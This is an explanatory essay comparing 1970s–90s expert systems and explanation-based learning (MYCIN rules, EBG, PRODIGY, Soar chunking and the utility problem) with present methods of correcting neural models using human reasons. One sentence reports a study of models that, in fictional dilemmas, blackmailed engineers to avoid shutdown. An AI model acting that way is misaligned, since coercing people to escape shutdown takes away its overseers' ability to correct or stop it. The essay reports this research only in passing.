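# What explanation-based learning and expert systems predict about correcting neural models with human reasons

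## What is being compared, and on what terms?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to improve computer systems by giving them people's reasons as well as people's answers. A human-provided reason is a person's statement of why an answer is right or wrong, or why a rule holds, made in order to change how a system behaves. From the 1970s to the 1990s, people gave such reasons mostly to expert systems, programs that do a specialist's task by applying stored, explicit knowledge. One of them, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. In a related line of research, explanation-based learning, a program proved why one example fitted a concept and generalised the proof into a rule. Today developers give human reasons to neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The older work left a long record of what human reasons achieved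 and how much effort they took. How much of that record applies to neural networks depends on how similar the two kinds of system are, and they have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Expert systems

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about a subject, and the inference engine works out which rules to apply to the case at hand. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on choosing antibiotics, kept most of its knowledge as production rules, which are IF-THEN statements that act when their conditions match the current state of the problem. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a typical rule, RULE036, in both code and English. Roughly paraphrased, if the organism is gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped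 and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a bacteroides.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If the physician is unsure about some of the conditions, the program lowers the certainty of the conclusion based on the least certain condition. To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieves every rule with a conclusion about identity and checks each rule's conditions one by one. If a condition is still unknown, it tries other rules that might settle it, and if those fail, it prompts the physician for the answer.

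The rule base grew to about 500 rules, and people corrected it one rule at a time. A medical expert stated the missing knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code, work that became known as knowledge engineering. When they added a rule to fix an error in a particular consultation, every condition of the rule had to be true of that patient. Van Melle thought people could add, delete or change single rules "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system". Much of the later trouble with expert systems is relevant to that claim.

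RULE036 gives a reason for an answer but doesn't explain why anaerobic, gram-negative rods tend to be bacteroides. A physician who typed WHY during a consultation got back the rule that the program was trying to apply.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as an image or a page of text), y is the output, and θ is the weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each of the network's simple units acts on the next. A training algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a very large number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts such models with ordinary software because they learn from data rather than from hand-written instructions.

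A language model therefore has no RULE036 to look up and fix. A user could ask MYCIN for its rules about blood cultures and get a list. Senator (2026) observes in *Implications for AI Research* that a language model's knowledge is spread over so many weights that it is hard or even impossible for people to examine. Someone who wants to correct the model can either change θ by training the model further or change x by adding to its input.

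Relying on a shortcut is the kind of error best suited to correction by reasons. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a good reason for it. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a model that could reach very high accuracy on medical images by detecting a watermark and ignoring the signs of disease. Measuring accuracy would not expose this fault, but an attribution might. An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input influenced a model's output, and the simplest version measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. In the faulty model, the watermark should get an abnormally high score.

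### Four ways of giving a neural model reasons

The most literal way is to mark which features should matter. A radiologist who diagnoses cancer from a scan can outline the suspicious area, and Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, treat that outline as an explanation of the diagnosis. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties:

total loss = L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ · L_exp(attributions, human marks)

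The first term grows when the model's answers are wrong, and the second grows when its attributions differ from the marks. λ sets the weight of the second term. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), for example, the second term penalises attribution that falls outside the boxes experts drew around the diseased areas.

People can also explain labels in natural language. In *Clarify* (2024), users without special expertise examine a model after a first round of training and describe the misleading cue it has picked up. One such description can cover a whole class of images, whereas an outline covers only one image. But an explanation that is clear to its writer may not help the model. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) included an artificial task whose answer depended on counting two particular integers in a sequence. Short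 explanations that pointed to those integers did not help the model, which received them only as more symbols at the end of the sequence. Fuller explanations did help, after 5,000 training examples.

A third way is to train a language model on a document that sets out rules and the reasons for them, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It gives reasons even for the few things that Anthropic wants its model Claude never to do. Anthropic argues that in situations no rule anticipated, a model that has absorbed the considerations behind a rule should do better than one that has only the rule. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Teaching Claude Why*, using models that had behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, in some cases by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown.

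Instruction files change x without changing the weights. They contain standing guidance that a language model reads before each task, and so far they are used mainly in programming. The sample file on the official page for the AGENTS.md format, for example, includes an instruction for a coding agent to run two checks before it saves its changes to the project. OpenAI released the format in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted it.

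"Single quotes, no semicolons", another line from an AGENTS.md sample, gives an order without a reason. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 code repositories and found that 0.9% came with a record of why someone had added them. Most instruction files therefore resemble MYCIN's rule base, in that people had reasons for the lines when they wrote them but left the reasons out.

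### Two meanings of "explanation-based learning"

Some recent papers use the old name for the new technique. In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) use "eXplanation Based Learning" (XBL) to mean refining a neural network with human feedback on its attributions. Other researchers call much the same thing explanation-guided learning, attention supervision or explanation alignment. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) uses "explanatory interactive learning" for a version that runs as a loop: a user picks a suspicious example, the model returns a decision with an explanation, the user corrects the explanation, and further training fits the model to the correction. The plainest name for the family is explanation supervision, which means training a neural network on human explanations as well as correct answers.

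The symbolic method of the 1980s, explanation-based learning (EBL), shares almost nothing with explanation supervision (XBL) except the word "explanation". An EBL program constructs the explanation itself, as a proof from stored facts and rules (its domain theory), whereas in XBL a person supplies it. EBL needs only one example and produces a new rule that a person can read. XBL usually trains on thousands of examples and changes the model's weights. The similar abbreviations are not a reason to treat a drawback measured in EBL as evidence about XBL.

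### Scalability, brittleness and upkeep

Scalability is how the benefit of corrections, and the time and money they take, change as their number grows. The obvious measure is the time or money spent per correction, taken at the tenth correction and again at the thousandth. Marking features takes considerable work. Hagos and colleagues cite a project that collected marks on 3,000 chest X-rays. They tried using only two examples, one good explanation and one bad. The model's attributions then covered slightly more of the relevant areas (a score of 0.705, up from 0.685), but its accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The method also saved less work than it seemed to, because they chose the two examples with the help of masks that radiologists had already made for the whole dataset. A low figure per correction is therefore of little use without a measure of the benefit. Because an outline covers one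 image and a production rule covers every case that meets its conditions, time or money per error removed is a fairer measure where the data are available.

Brittleness is failure on cases slightly outside those a correction was written for. Senator counts it among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology, because the systems gave unreliable results at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. For example, if nobody has tested whether the organism grows without oxygen, MYCIN does not apply RULE036, however well the other two conditions fit.

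The measure here is the error rate on nearby cases, which researchers can construct for neural networks. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and put a coloured square in the corner as a shortcut. In the strongest version, the square's colour matched the type of clothing at a rate of 0.95 during training. They then tested the model on images where the colour was random, which for ten types of clothing means a match rate of 0.1. The drop in accuracy from tests where the colour predicts the clothing to tests where it doesn't shows how much the model relied on the square.

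Checking whether the model's attributions now match the human marks is no substitute for this test, because attributions can improve much more than behaviour does. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training that acted directly on attributions raised the share falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, across several kinds of shortcut, but raised average accuracy with the shortcut randomised by at most 1.6 points.

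Upkeep is the work of keeping corrections right as errors surface and the world changes. One could measure it as the share of corrections that people revise each year, and it helps to record why. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to sort changes to instruction files by the standard categories of software maintenance. These are corrective (repairing a fault), adaptive (following a change in the surroundings), preventive, perfective and additive. The first two matter most for a comparison with expert systems, because a fault in the original correction and a change in the world call for different remedies.

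A low revision rate, though, can mean either that corrections are sound or that nobody maintains them. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that 40.4% of the instruction files they analysed had a single recorded modification. That roughly fits *Agent READMEs* (2025), where 67.0% of the files for the coding agent Claude Code had changed on more than one occasion and a third had not. Some of the files left alone may be good. But Shanto and colleagues also compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects that keep several instruction files, and the guidance diverged in 16.1% of the pairs. One popular project had two files that prescribed different tools for checking the same code's formatting. The difference may be deliberate, since the files serve different agents. If it is not, one of the files is out of date, and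 a count of revisions would miss it. Measuring upkeep therefore also requires the share of standing corrections that are wrong today.

### What lets an old record predict a new one

Senator compares the boom of the 1980s with the present one and finds crowded conferences, heavy investment and a dependence on special hardware in both, along with some differences. He concludes that the present boom could end in disillusionment, a soft landing, or success on a scale that transforms the world. This is a sensible caution against overclaiming, but it does not predict whether a neural model will be better or worse after a thousand corrections, or by how much.

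A maintenance problem in expert systems gives reason to expect the same problem in neural models only if the process that caused it also operates there. Suppose a rule base needed constant repair because the products it described kept changing. That process does not depend on how a system stores its knowledge, so it should also affect an instruction file, and a model's weights wherever they encode facts that change. Now suppose the rule base needed repair because its conditions had to match exactly. An instruction file has no such matching step, and a network's output can vary by degrees with its input, so this problem may not carry over, although networks have their own failures on nearby cases. The amount of repair alone would not show which process caused it.

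We can tell rival explanations apart by testing a prediction on which they disagree. Chakrabarti used this approach to find out why instruction files keep growing. If instructions go stale as a project changes, people should delete older instructions at a higher rate than newer ones. If people forget why an instruction is there and are afraid to remove it, they should delete older ones at a lower rate. The rate fell with age. This could also happen if people deleted bad instructions early and kept good ones, but a model built on that assumption fitted the data worse than a constant deletion rate did. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as we would expect if knowing the reason makes deletion safer. An old rule base with a surviving change log would allow the same test. If its maintainers also grew less willing to delete a rule the longer it had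 stood, lost reasons could be a mechanism that the two eras share.

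## How did explanation-based learning turn one explained example into a rule?

Most learning programs of the early 1980s found rules by comparing many examples of a concept and looking for features that the positive examples shared. In a toy case from *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods* (Danyluk, 1989), the simplest such program compares two ceramic cups with a ceramic object that has no handle, and concludes that a cup must have a handle and be ceramic. The program cannot distinguish a feature that makes something a cup from one that both cups happened to have.

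Explanation-based learning (EBL) avoided this problem by giving the program knowledge of the subject in advance. Several groups had already built such programs when *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) reduced them to one general procedure, known as EBG.

### What the program starts with

EBG takes four inputs. The running example in the paper is about when it is safe to stack one object on another.

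The target concept defines what the program should learn to recognise. Here, x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y.

The training example is a single positive case in which a red box, OBJ1, stands on a blue endtable, OBJ2. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The description also includes irrelevant facts, such as who owns each object.

The domain theory includes four entries that matter here:

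- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An endtable weighs 5, unless there is better information (a default).
- If one object weighs less than another, it is lighter.
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The operationality criterion limits the learned rule to terms that describe examples, such as volume, density and colour, or that are easy to check, such as "less than". Without this limit there would be nothing to learn, because the definition of the target concept would already be a correct answer. The definition "safe if lighter" is true but of little use to a program that is given only volumes and densities.

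The reasons people provide here are the general rules in the domain theory, such as those about weight. Nobody tells the program why this box is safe on this table.

### Proving, then generalising

The program first proves that the example fits the target concept. For the box and the endtable, the proof looks like this, with each line resting on the lines indented beneath it:

```
SAFE-TO-STACK(OBJ1, OBJ2)
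  LIGHTER(OBJ1, OBJ2)
    WEIGHT(OBJ1, 0.1)
      VOLUME(OBJ1, 1)
      DENSITY(OBJ1, 0.1)
    WEIGHT(OBJ2, 5)
      OBJ2 is an ENDTABLE
    LESS(0.1, 5)
```

Every branch of the proof has to end in something the operationality criterion allows. The rule leaves out facts that the proof doesn't use, such as the colours, the owners and the fact that OBJ1 is a box.

The proof still concerns one object that weighs 0.1. Some earlier programs generalised by swapping the names and values in a proof for variables, but that isn't always enough. If the program let the volume and density take any value, it would lose the requirement that the object be light. EBG instead regresses the target concept through the proof. It starts from the general statement SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) and works backwards, finding at each step what must hold for the same rule to apply again:

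1. SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) holds if LIGHTER(x, y). The proof did not use the "not fragile" alternative, so the program ignores it.
2. LIGHTER(x, y) holds if x weighs w1, y weighs w2, and w1 is less than w2.
3. x weighs w1 if it has volume v1 and density d1, with w1 = v1 × d1.
4. y weighs w2 if y is an endtable, with w2 = 5.
5. Putting these values into "w1 is less than w2" gives v1 × d1 < 5.

The conditions left at the end form the new rule:

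VOLUME(x, v1) ∧ DENSITY(x, d1) ∧ LESS(v1 × d1, 5) ∧ ISA(y, ENDTABLE) → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

In English, anything whose volume times density is less than 5 is safe to stack on any endtable.

| In the example | In the learned rule |
|---|---|
| OBJ1 and OBJ2 | Any x and any y |
| Volume 1, density 0.1 | Any volume and density whose product is below 5 |
| OBJ2 is an endtable | Unchanged |
| Weight of 5, from the default | The fixed number 5 |
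| Colours, owners, OBJ1 being a box | Dropped |

The condition on the product of volume and density is impressive because it appears nowhere in the description of the example. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program that learned by comparing examples would have to search through vast numbers of simpler, irrelevant features before it reached this one.

The rule is narrower than the target concept. For instance, it doesn't cover a sturdy shelf, because the proof relied on weight and on the default for endtables. To handle shelves, a program would have to explain another example and learn another rule.

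In principle, the program could derive rules like this one without an example. But if it worked out every possible cup design from the definition of a cup, it would spend most of its effort on cups that nobody will ever make. The example directs it to a consequence of the theory that is likely to be useful, and can also spare it a difficult search. Ellman notes in the 1989 survey *Explanation-Based Learning* that it is much easier to check that eight queens on a chessboard do not attack one another than to find such an arrangement.

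### DeJong and Mooney's objections

At the University of Illinois, DeJong and Mooney were working on programs that learned general plans from stories and demonstrations. In one story, John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint, locks her in his hotel room, telephones her millionaire father, and exchanges her for $250,000. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in a separate work also called *Explanation-Based Learning*, object that EBG would learn too narrow a concept of kidnapping from this story. EBG keeps the terms used in the proof, so its concept would require the kidnapper to telephone. A ransom note would not count, although all that matters is that the father learns of the demand.

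The stacking rule has a similar defect. Suppose the domain theory also includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, and the program is given an ashtray of unknown density. The theory implies that the ashtray is lighter than an endtable. The learned rule cannot derive this, because it calculates weight only from volume and density.

They also criticise the operationality criterion, because a condition written in permitted terms can still be hard to check. "Provable" is easy to evaluate for 2 + 2 = 4 but was very hard to evaluate for Fermat's last theorem. Even volume, which the stacking rule uses, can be hard to work out for an irregular solid.

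One objection is that regression can produce an incorrect rule. In the example given, a program proves that John, who is depressed and has bought a gun, will kill himself. Regression produces conditions about a single person but leaves the conclusion as KILL(x, y), as if x and y could be different people. The published procedure needed an extra pass through the proof to correct the conclusion.

Their alternative keeps two lists of substitutions while the program builds the proof. The SPECIFIC list ties the general rules to this example, so it records that John fills both places in KILL. The GENERAL list contains only the substitutions that connect the rules to each other, so it records that one person must fill both places. Applying the GENERAL list to the proof gives the correct conclusion, KILL(w, w), without a second pass.

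By itself this gives the same conditions as regression. The program can also remove parts of the proof before it generalises, which is the larger change. To do this it uses schemata, which are stored knowledge about how to achieve a goal. The Illinois program already had schemata for capturing someone and for bargaining. If the details of how John captured Mary add nothing important to the general schema, the program deletes the gun, the car and the hotel room. It also replaces "telephone" with "communicate", and "father" with someone who has a close relationship with the victim. In the resulting plan, one person captures another, informs a third who has money and cares about the captive, and trades the captive for the money.

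A goal then counts as operational if the program has a schema for it. The program therefore no longer needs a separate list, and the range of permitted conditions grows as it learns.

DeJong and Mooney also wanted programs to learn by watching experts, who would not have to put their methods into words. Such programs need to be careful about copying the expert. In one demonstration, a robot arm builds a miniature bench by lifting a piece, moving it sideways, rotating it and lowering it into place. EBG would keep all four movements. The alternative method replaces the first three with a single, more efficient movement if the robot's theory already includes that movement.

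These changes make the learned rules more general by relying more on background knowledge. The program can replace the telephone with a letter only because someone has told it that both are ways of communicating.

### Did the program learn anything?

The domain theory implies the stacking rule even without the example of the box. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, argues that explanation-based learning programs therefore gain no knowledge. He uses Allen Newell's "knowledge level" description of computer systems, in which a system counts as knowing everything that follows logically from what it has stored, however long it would take to work out.

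One of his examples is LEX2, a program that solved problems in integral calculus and learned when each operation was worth trying. Before learning, it could already solve every solvable problem within its repertoire, given enough time and memory. Learning made it faster but did not change it at the knowledge level.

For contrast, Dietterich describes MRS, a database program that can draw logical conclusions. Once a user tells it that all men are mortal, and later that Homer is a man, it can answer that Homer is mortal. The new knowledge came from the user. Without outside input, Dietterich writes, a deductive system "has no source of novelty". On this account, a human reason adds knowledge when someone puts it into the domain theory, and EBL then works out a convenient form of what the theory already contains.

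Mitchell and colleagues accept that EBG only draws out what its theory implies, but they think that description alone is misleading because making the implications usable is a substantial achievement. The rules of chess, for example, imply the best possible strategy, yet someone who has just learned them plays badly.

Dietterich was uneasy that, by his own definition, a grandmaster gains no knowledge beyond the rules of chess from years of study. He suggested treating the player as two systems, one that has the rules and another that stores familiar good and bad positions and gains knowledge as the player studies.

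Subramanian and Smith give a simpler answer, which Ellman describes. They count a system as knowing only what it can derive with limited effort, such as within a fixed number of steps. The proof about the box applies four rules: one for each of the two weights, one for "lighter" and one for "safe to stack". The learned rule reaches the same conclusion in one step. A program that could apply at most three rules could therefore reach the conclusion only after learning.

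This seems to be the more useful way to think about real programs, which always have limited time. Learned rules do not guarantee an overall gain, though, because checking a large collection of them also takes time (the utility problem). Dietterich's main point also still holds, since greater speed does not add a missing fact or correct a false one. To learn something that the theory does not imply, a program has to get information from its examples as well. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, tested ways of doing this by using several positive examples to find the right specialisation of a concept that the theory defines too broadly.

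### Three kinds of imperfect theory

EBG works as described only if the domain theory is complete and correct and the program can construct proofs from it in a reasonable time. Mitchell and colleagues thought these conditions were unrealistic for most real-world tasks. Danyluk groups the possible faults into three types.

An incomplete theory lacks knowledge that an explanation needs. Economic theory, for example, cannot prove why a particular company's shares doubled in a year. It may suggest that the company's cash reserves were relevant and that the president's middle initial was not, but EBG needs a proof to work back through. Missing knowledge can also leave too many explanations. *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (Rajamoney and DeJong, 1987) describes a program that observes someone heating a mixture of alcohol and water while liquid collects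 in a second, cold container. Its theory does not specify which liquid boils first, so the program constructs three explanations, in which the collected liquid is alcohol, water or a mixture of the two. If it generalises the wrong one, it will not learn how to distil alcohol.

An intractable theory contains enough information for a proof, but the proof would take too long. The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move leads to at least a draw for White, yet no one would try to prove it from the rules alone. People use approximations instead, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. These approximations make the proofs manageable but are sometimes false, so adding them can make the theory incorrect.

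An incorrect theory includes something false, such as Danyluk's imagined medical theory in which smelling flowers causes lung cancer. The original list by Mitchell and colleagues had a category for inconsistent theories, which support two incompatible conclusions, but none for incorrect ones. Their own stacking theory is inconsistent because it can assign an endtable one weight by default and another from its volume and density. Rajamoney and DeJong pointed out that such a conflict may come from a false rule that the program should discard, or from a missing fact that would have resolved it.

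They also described how a program might notice each fault. If a fact is missing, the program may be unable to complete an explanation, or it may find several. If the theory is intractable, the program runs out of time or memory. The program can detect a false rule only if the rule leads to a contradiction. If nothing in the theory or the program's observations conflicts with the rule, the program can't tell the faulty proof from a sound one.

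### How one case produces a wrong rule

Suppose a program has the false rule that smelling flowers causes lung cancer, and its training example is a lung cancer patient who has smelled them. It can prove that the flowers caused the disease. It then drops the patient's name and other details and generalises the proof to everyone who smells flowers. The resulting rule has the same logical backing as a true one. A program that compared cases could find evidence against the rule in a single healthy gardener, but EBG has no step that would take the gardener into account.

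The stacking theory sensibly used 5 as a default weight for endtables, but the learned rule treats it as a fixed number, which can cause errors. Suppose a fragile endtable has a volume of 4 and a density of 0.5, so it weighs 2, and a box has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.4, so it weighs 4. The box is heavier than the table, so it is not safe to stack by the original definition. But the learned rule classifies it as safe because 4 is less than 5. The full theory could have exposed the problem by producing two weights for the table, 5 and 2. The learned rule never calculates the table's weight, so this conflict doesn't appear.

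The error can also begin with a reason that is true of the case it came from. ANALOGY, a program by Patrick Winston and colleagues, learned what cups look like from examples that people had annotated with causes. One annotation linked a suitcase's handle to the fact that someone could lift it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an annotation on one object does not justify a rule about all objects, and that the program relied on such a rule as an assumption. DeJong and Mooney give the example of a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail. The program would accept it as a cup, but someone holding it by the handle could not easily drink from it because their hand would be in the way.

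Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition of a cup does not solve the problem, because each requirement can hold separately while the two interfere with each other. A program that checked for every possible interaction would be far too slow. DeJong and Mooney suggest using the simplified theory until it fails, then examining the stored proof to find the step responsible and narrowing the rule. *Using and Refining Simplifications* (1989) applies this approach to plans. Its program checks whether a plan achieves its goal and, if the result is unexpected, explains what happened and uses the explanation to refine the plan. This makes a faulty theory less dangerous where failures are visible, but the program must still act on the bad rule before it can correct it.

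A reason generalises only as well as the background theory used to interpret it. The telephone and the suitcase handle were both good reasons in their original settings. The program's theory included telephoning as one way to communicate, so "telephone" generalised well. But "handle" generalised badly because the theory had nothing about how holding a handle could interfere with drinking.

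## Why did adding correct rules sometimes make a system slower?

A rule produced by explanation-based learning can replace a long proof with a single step, but the program must first test the rule's conditions. If the rule rarely applies, these tests can take more time than the rule saves. This is the utility problem, and it can arise even when every rule is correct. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that the cumulative benefits of applying learned knowledge must outweigh the cumulative effort of checking whether it applies.

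### Minton's measure of utility

Steven Minton studied the problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that he and Jaime Carbonell conceived at Carnegie Mellon University. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, describe it as a testbed for the effect of learning on performance. Minton valued each rule by the time it saved or wasted. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give his formula:

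utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average matching cost

Average savings is the average search time the program avoids when the rule applies. Frequency of application is the probability that the rule applies when the program tests it. Average matching cost is the average time the test takes, whether or not the rule applies.

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies in 2% of decisions and takes 5 milliseconds to test:

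200 × 0.02 − 5 = −1

Over 1,000 decisions, the program saves a total of 4 seconds on the 20 occasions when the rule applies, but it spends 5 seconds testing the rule. Each decision therefore takes 1 millisecond longer on average. If the rule applied in 5% of decisions, it would save a net 5 milliseconds per decision, so whether it is worth keeping depends on the set of problems. It also depends on the program's other rules. If one of them already steers the program away from the same dead end, the new rule saves no time, but the program still has to test it.

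### The PRODIGY experiments

PRODIGY plans by searching through possible actions. At each step it chooses which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which kind of action to use and which objects to use it on. Its learned rules, called control rules, select, reject or rank these options. For example, if the goals are to have block A on block B and block B on block C, a control rule can make PRODIGY put B on C first. If it put A on B first, it would have to take A off again to move B.

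The learning module, PRODIGY/EBL, derived such rules by proving why a choice had succeeded, failed, interfered with another goal or been the only one left. It then simplified each rule to make it faster to test, estimated its utility from the training example, and monitored it on later problems. It discarded rules that took more time to test than they appeared to save, and typically kept only about 20%.

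Minton reported his experiments in a 1988 book, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, and in *Quantitative results concerning the utility of explanation-based learning* (1990). He used three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. After a training phase and a phase for evaluating the rules, he tested PRODIGY on randomly generated problems of increasing complexity. According to Zito-Wolf's 1991 review of the book, the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast as it was without learning, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, control rules also did better than macro-operators, which are stored sequences of actions reused as a single step. Simplifying the rules and discarding low-utility ones were both critical to the result.

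The gain is real but smaller than one might expect. A good control rule reduces the number of options at each step, so the savings should grow exponentially as problems get longer, but Zito-Wolf could not find this pattern clearly in the data. The training problems were also designed to become gradually harder, because PRODIGY tended to learn overly specific rules from complicated examples. People who deploy such a program may not be able to choose its examples so carefully. Weaknesses in such experiments were not unusual. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) identified methodological problems in several published evaluations that could affect their conclusions.

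### Why PRODIGY/EBL worked on those problems

Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts between goals, although EBL research had concentrated on explaining successes. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) accounts for this with the theory that the method relies on finding nonrecursive explanations, which do not use the same rule repeatedly within one proof.

To pick up the bottom block of a tower, a robot must first remove all the blocks above it, starting from the top. A proof based on a tower of four blocks repeats the removal step for each block, and EBL turns it into a rule about towers of four. The program needs another rule for towers of five, and it has to test both. Explanations of failure are often much shorter. No block can be on top of itself, so PRODIGY can reject any goal that requires this with a single condition, however many blocks there are.

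Subramanian and Feldman (1990) similarly found, in *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories*, that using EBL to form recursive combined rules was not worthwhile without very strong assumptions about which problems would come up later. Minton himself accepted that overly specific rules were a problem. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* (Etzioni and Minton, 1992), he and Etzioni criticised the methods PRODIGY used to generalise its rules.

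If the structure of the problems determines whether EBL helps, a program might find the useful rules from that structure alone. Etzioni wrote such a program, STATIC, which analyses the definition of a domain without any training examples. It matched PRODIGY/EBL's performance in each of Minton's domains. Etzioni (1991) reported in *STATIC* that it also acquired its control knowledge 26 to 77 times faster and sped PRODIGY up by as much as three times the amount that PRODIGY/EBL did. This weakens the argument that a program needs an example to find the useful consequences of its theory, at least in these small domains.

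### Expensive chunks in Soar

A few rules can be enough to slow a program down. Soar, a general problem-solving program, learns by "chunking", a form of explanation-based learning. When Soar cannot determine its next step, it makes resolving the difficulty a subgoal. Once it succeeds, it stores a rule, or chunk, whose conditions are the facts the solution relied on, so that it can skip the work next time.

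Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared eight tasks before and after chunking. Chunking cut the number of actions Soar took by a factor of at least five in every task, but in four of them it increased the total time Soar spent matching rules. In a magic-square puzzle, Soar added only five chunks. It then took 6.6 times fewer actions, but matching rules for each action took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. These four tasks were the only such cases they found among several dozen in Soar's history.

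Long lists of conditions accounted for only a small part of the slowdown. The order of the conditions mattered more, and a better order made each action two to three times faster in the affected tasks. But the algorithm that found the best order could take an hour on a single rule.

The underlying cause was that Soar could store several values under one attribute. In a grid navigation task, for example, it recorded a point's four neighbours simply as "connected" to it. After finding a four-step route, it learned a chunk that matches any chain of four connections between the current point and the destination. Soar's matcher has to find every way of satisfying a rule's conditions and cannot use hints to narrow the search, so it follows 4 connections from the starting point, then 16, 64 and 256, for a total of 340 partial matches. Before it learned the chunk, Soar handled only four partial matches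 at each step.

Tambe and colleagues removed this branching by allowing only one value per attribute. In the grid, each point had separate attributes for the neighbours above, below, left and right. A chunk learned from the same route then needs only four partial matches, but it applies only to routes that go up, right, up and right. Soar has to learn 25 such chunks to cover everything the original chunk covered, but together they need only 100 partial matches. For six-step routes, 49 narrow chunks need 294 partial matches, while one general chunk needs 5,460.

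Actual run times showed the same advantage. In this comparison, Soar kept learning in the restricted language until its chunks covered as many cases as the original chunks.

| Task | Original language: seconds before and after learning | Restricted language: seconds before and after learning | Chunks learned: original, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7, 34.6 | 26.7, 8.9 | 11, 86 |
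| 2-Queens | 4.5, 13.5 | 3.6, 0.4 | 3, 3 |
| Grid | 23.4, 12.7 | 19.8, 3.1 | 17, 142 |
| Magic-square | 13.9, 18.7 | 12.6, 2.7 | 5, 5 |

Measured by run time, which includes work other than matching, the grid task became faster even in the original language, while the other three tasks became slower. All four became much faster in the restricted language.

### What the remedies gave up

The restricted language made each chunk less general, so Soar needed more examples to learn the same amount. In the worst case, where every destination has its own separate route, matching all the narrow chunks takes as much computation as matching the general one. The only advantage then is that the computation increases gradually, as Soar encounters each route. Programmers also had to reorganise any task that relied on simple sets of objects. This was sometimes easy, as with R1-Soar, a program of about 450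 rules that did part of the job of configuring computers. It took two person-days to convert because it used only four such sets.

PRODIGY kept its more expressive language and discarded rules selectively. Selective discarding requires enough experience to estimate each rule's utility, and the estimates can be wrong. Zito-Wolf points out that useless rules can reduce the savings credited to good ones, so the program may misjudge both. Discarding rules also risks losing one that the program will need when the mix of problems changes.

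Later systems used statistics to select rules more reliably. Composer added a rule only after showing, to a chosen level of confidence, that it would help, and then re-evaluated the remaining candidates with the new rule in place. PALO offered stronger guarantees but needed even more training problems. Greiner and Likuski (1989), in *Incorporating Redundant Learned Rules*, showed that deciding whether and where to add a learned rule is easy in some special cases but intractable in general, so one should not expect a perfect general solution.

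Another approach was to keep the rules but limit when the program used them. This matters most for rules that combine several steps, because a program that tries such a rule and fails to reach its goal falls back on the original rules and repeats some of the same work. Mooney (1989), in *The Effect of Rule Use on the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning*, found that unrestricted use of learned rules eventually slowed a program down, whereas limiting their use could preserve the benefit. Markovitch and Scott (1989), in *Utilization Filtering*, switched off stored results according to the probability that a subgoal would fail, and performance improved by a factor of three. The drawback is that the program may ignore a stored result when it would have helped.

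A program can also reduce the work of using rules by approximating them, as the system in *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* did. But if it removes a condition that the proof required, the proof no longer guarantees the rule. Most of these methods improved average performance, but *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that the heuristic methods could still produce a rule that took more work to use than solving the problem with the original rules. The restricted language avoided that risk by limiting the work needed to match each rule, whether a person or the program had written it.

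### The general utility problem

In 1990 Lawrence Holder proposed that the slowdown was one case of a "general utility problem", in which a system's performance eventually gets worse as it accumulates learned knowledge of low value. The problem also occurs in inductive learning, where a program finds patterns across many examples. Holder and Chaudhry's *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning* explains that the usual cause there is overfitting. As a model gains more adjustable parameters relative to its data, it can fit accidental patterns that do not recur in new cases, so its error rate on those cases rises.

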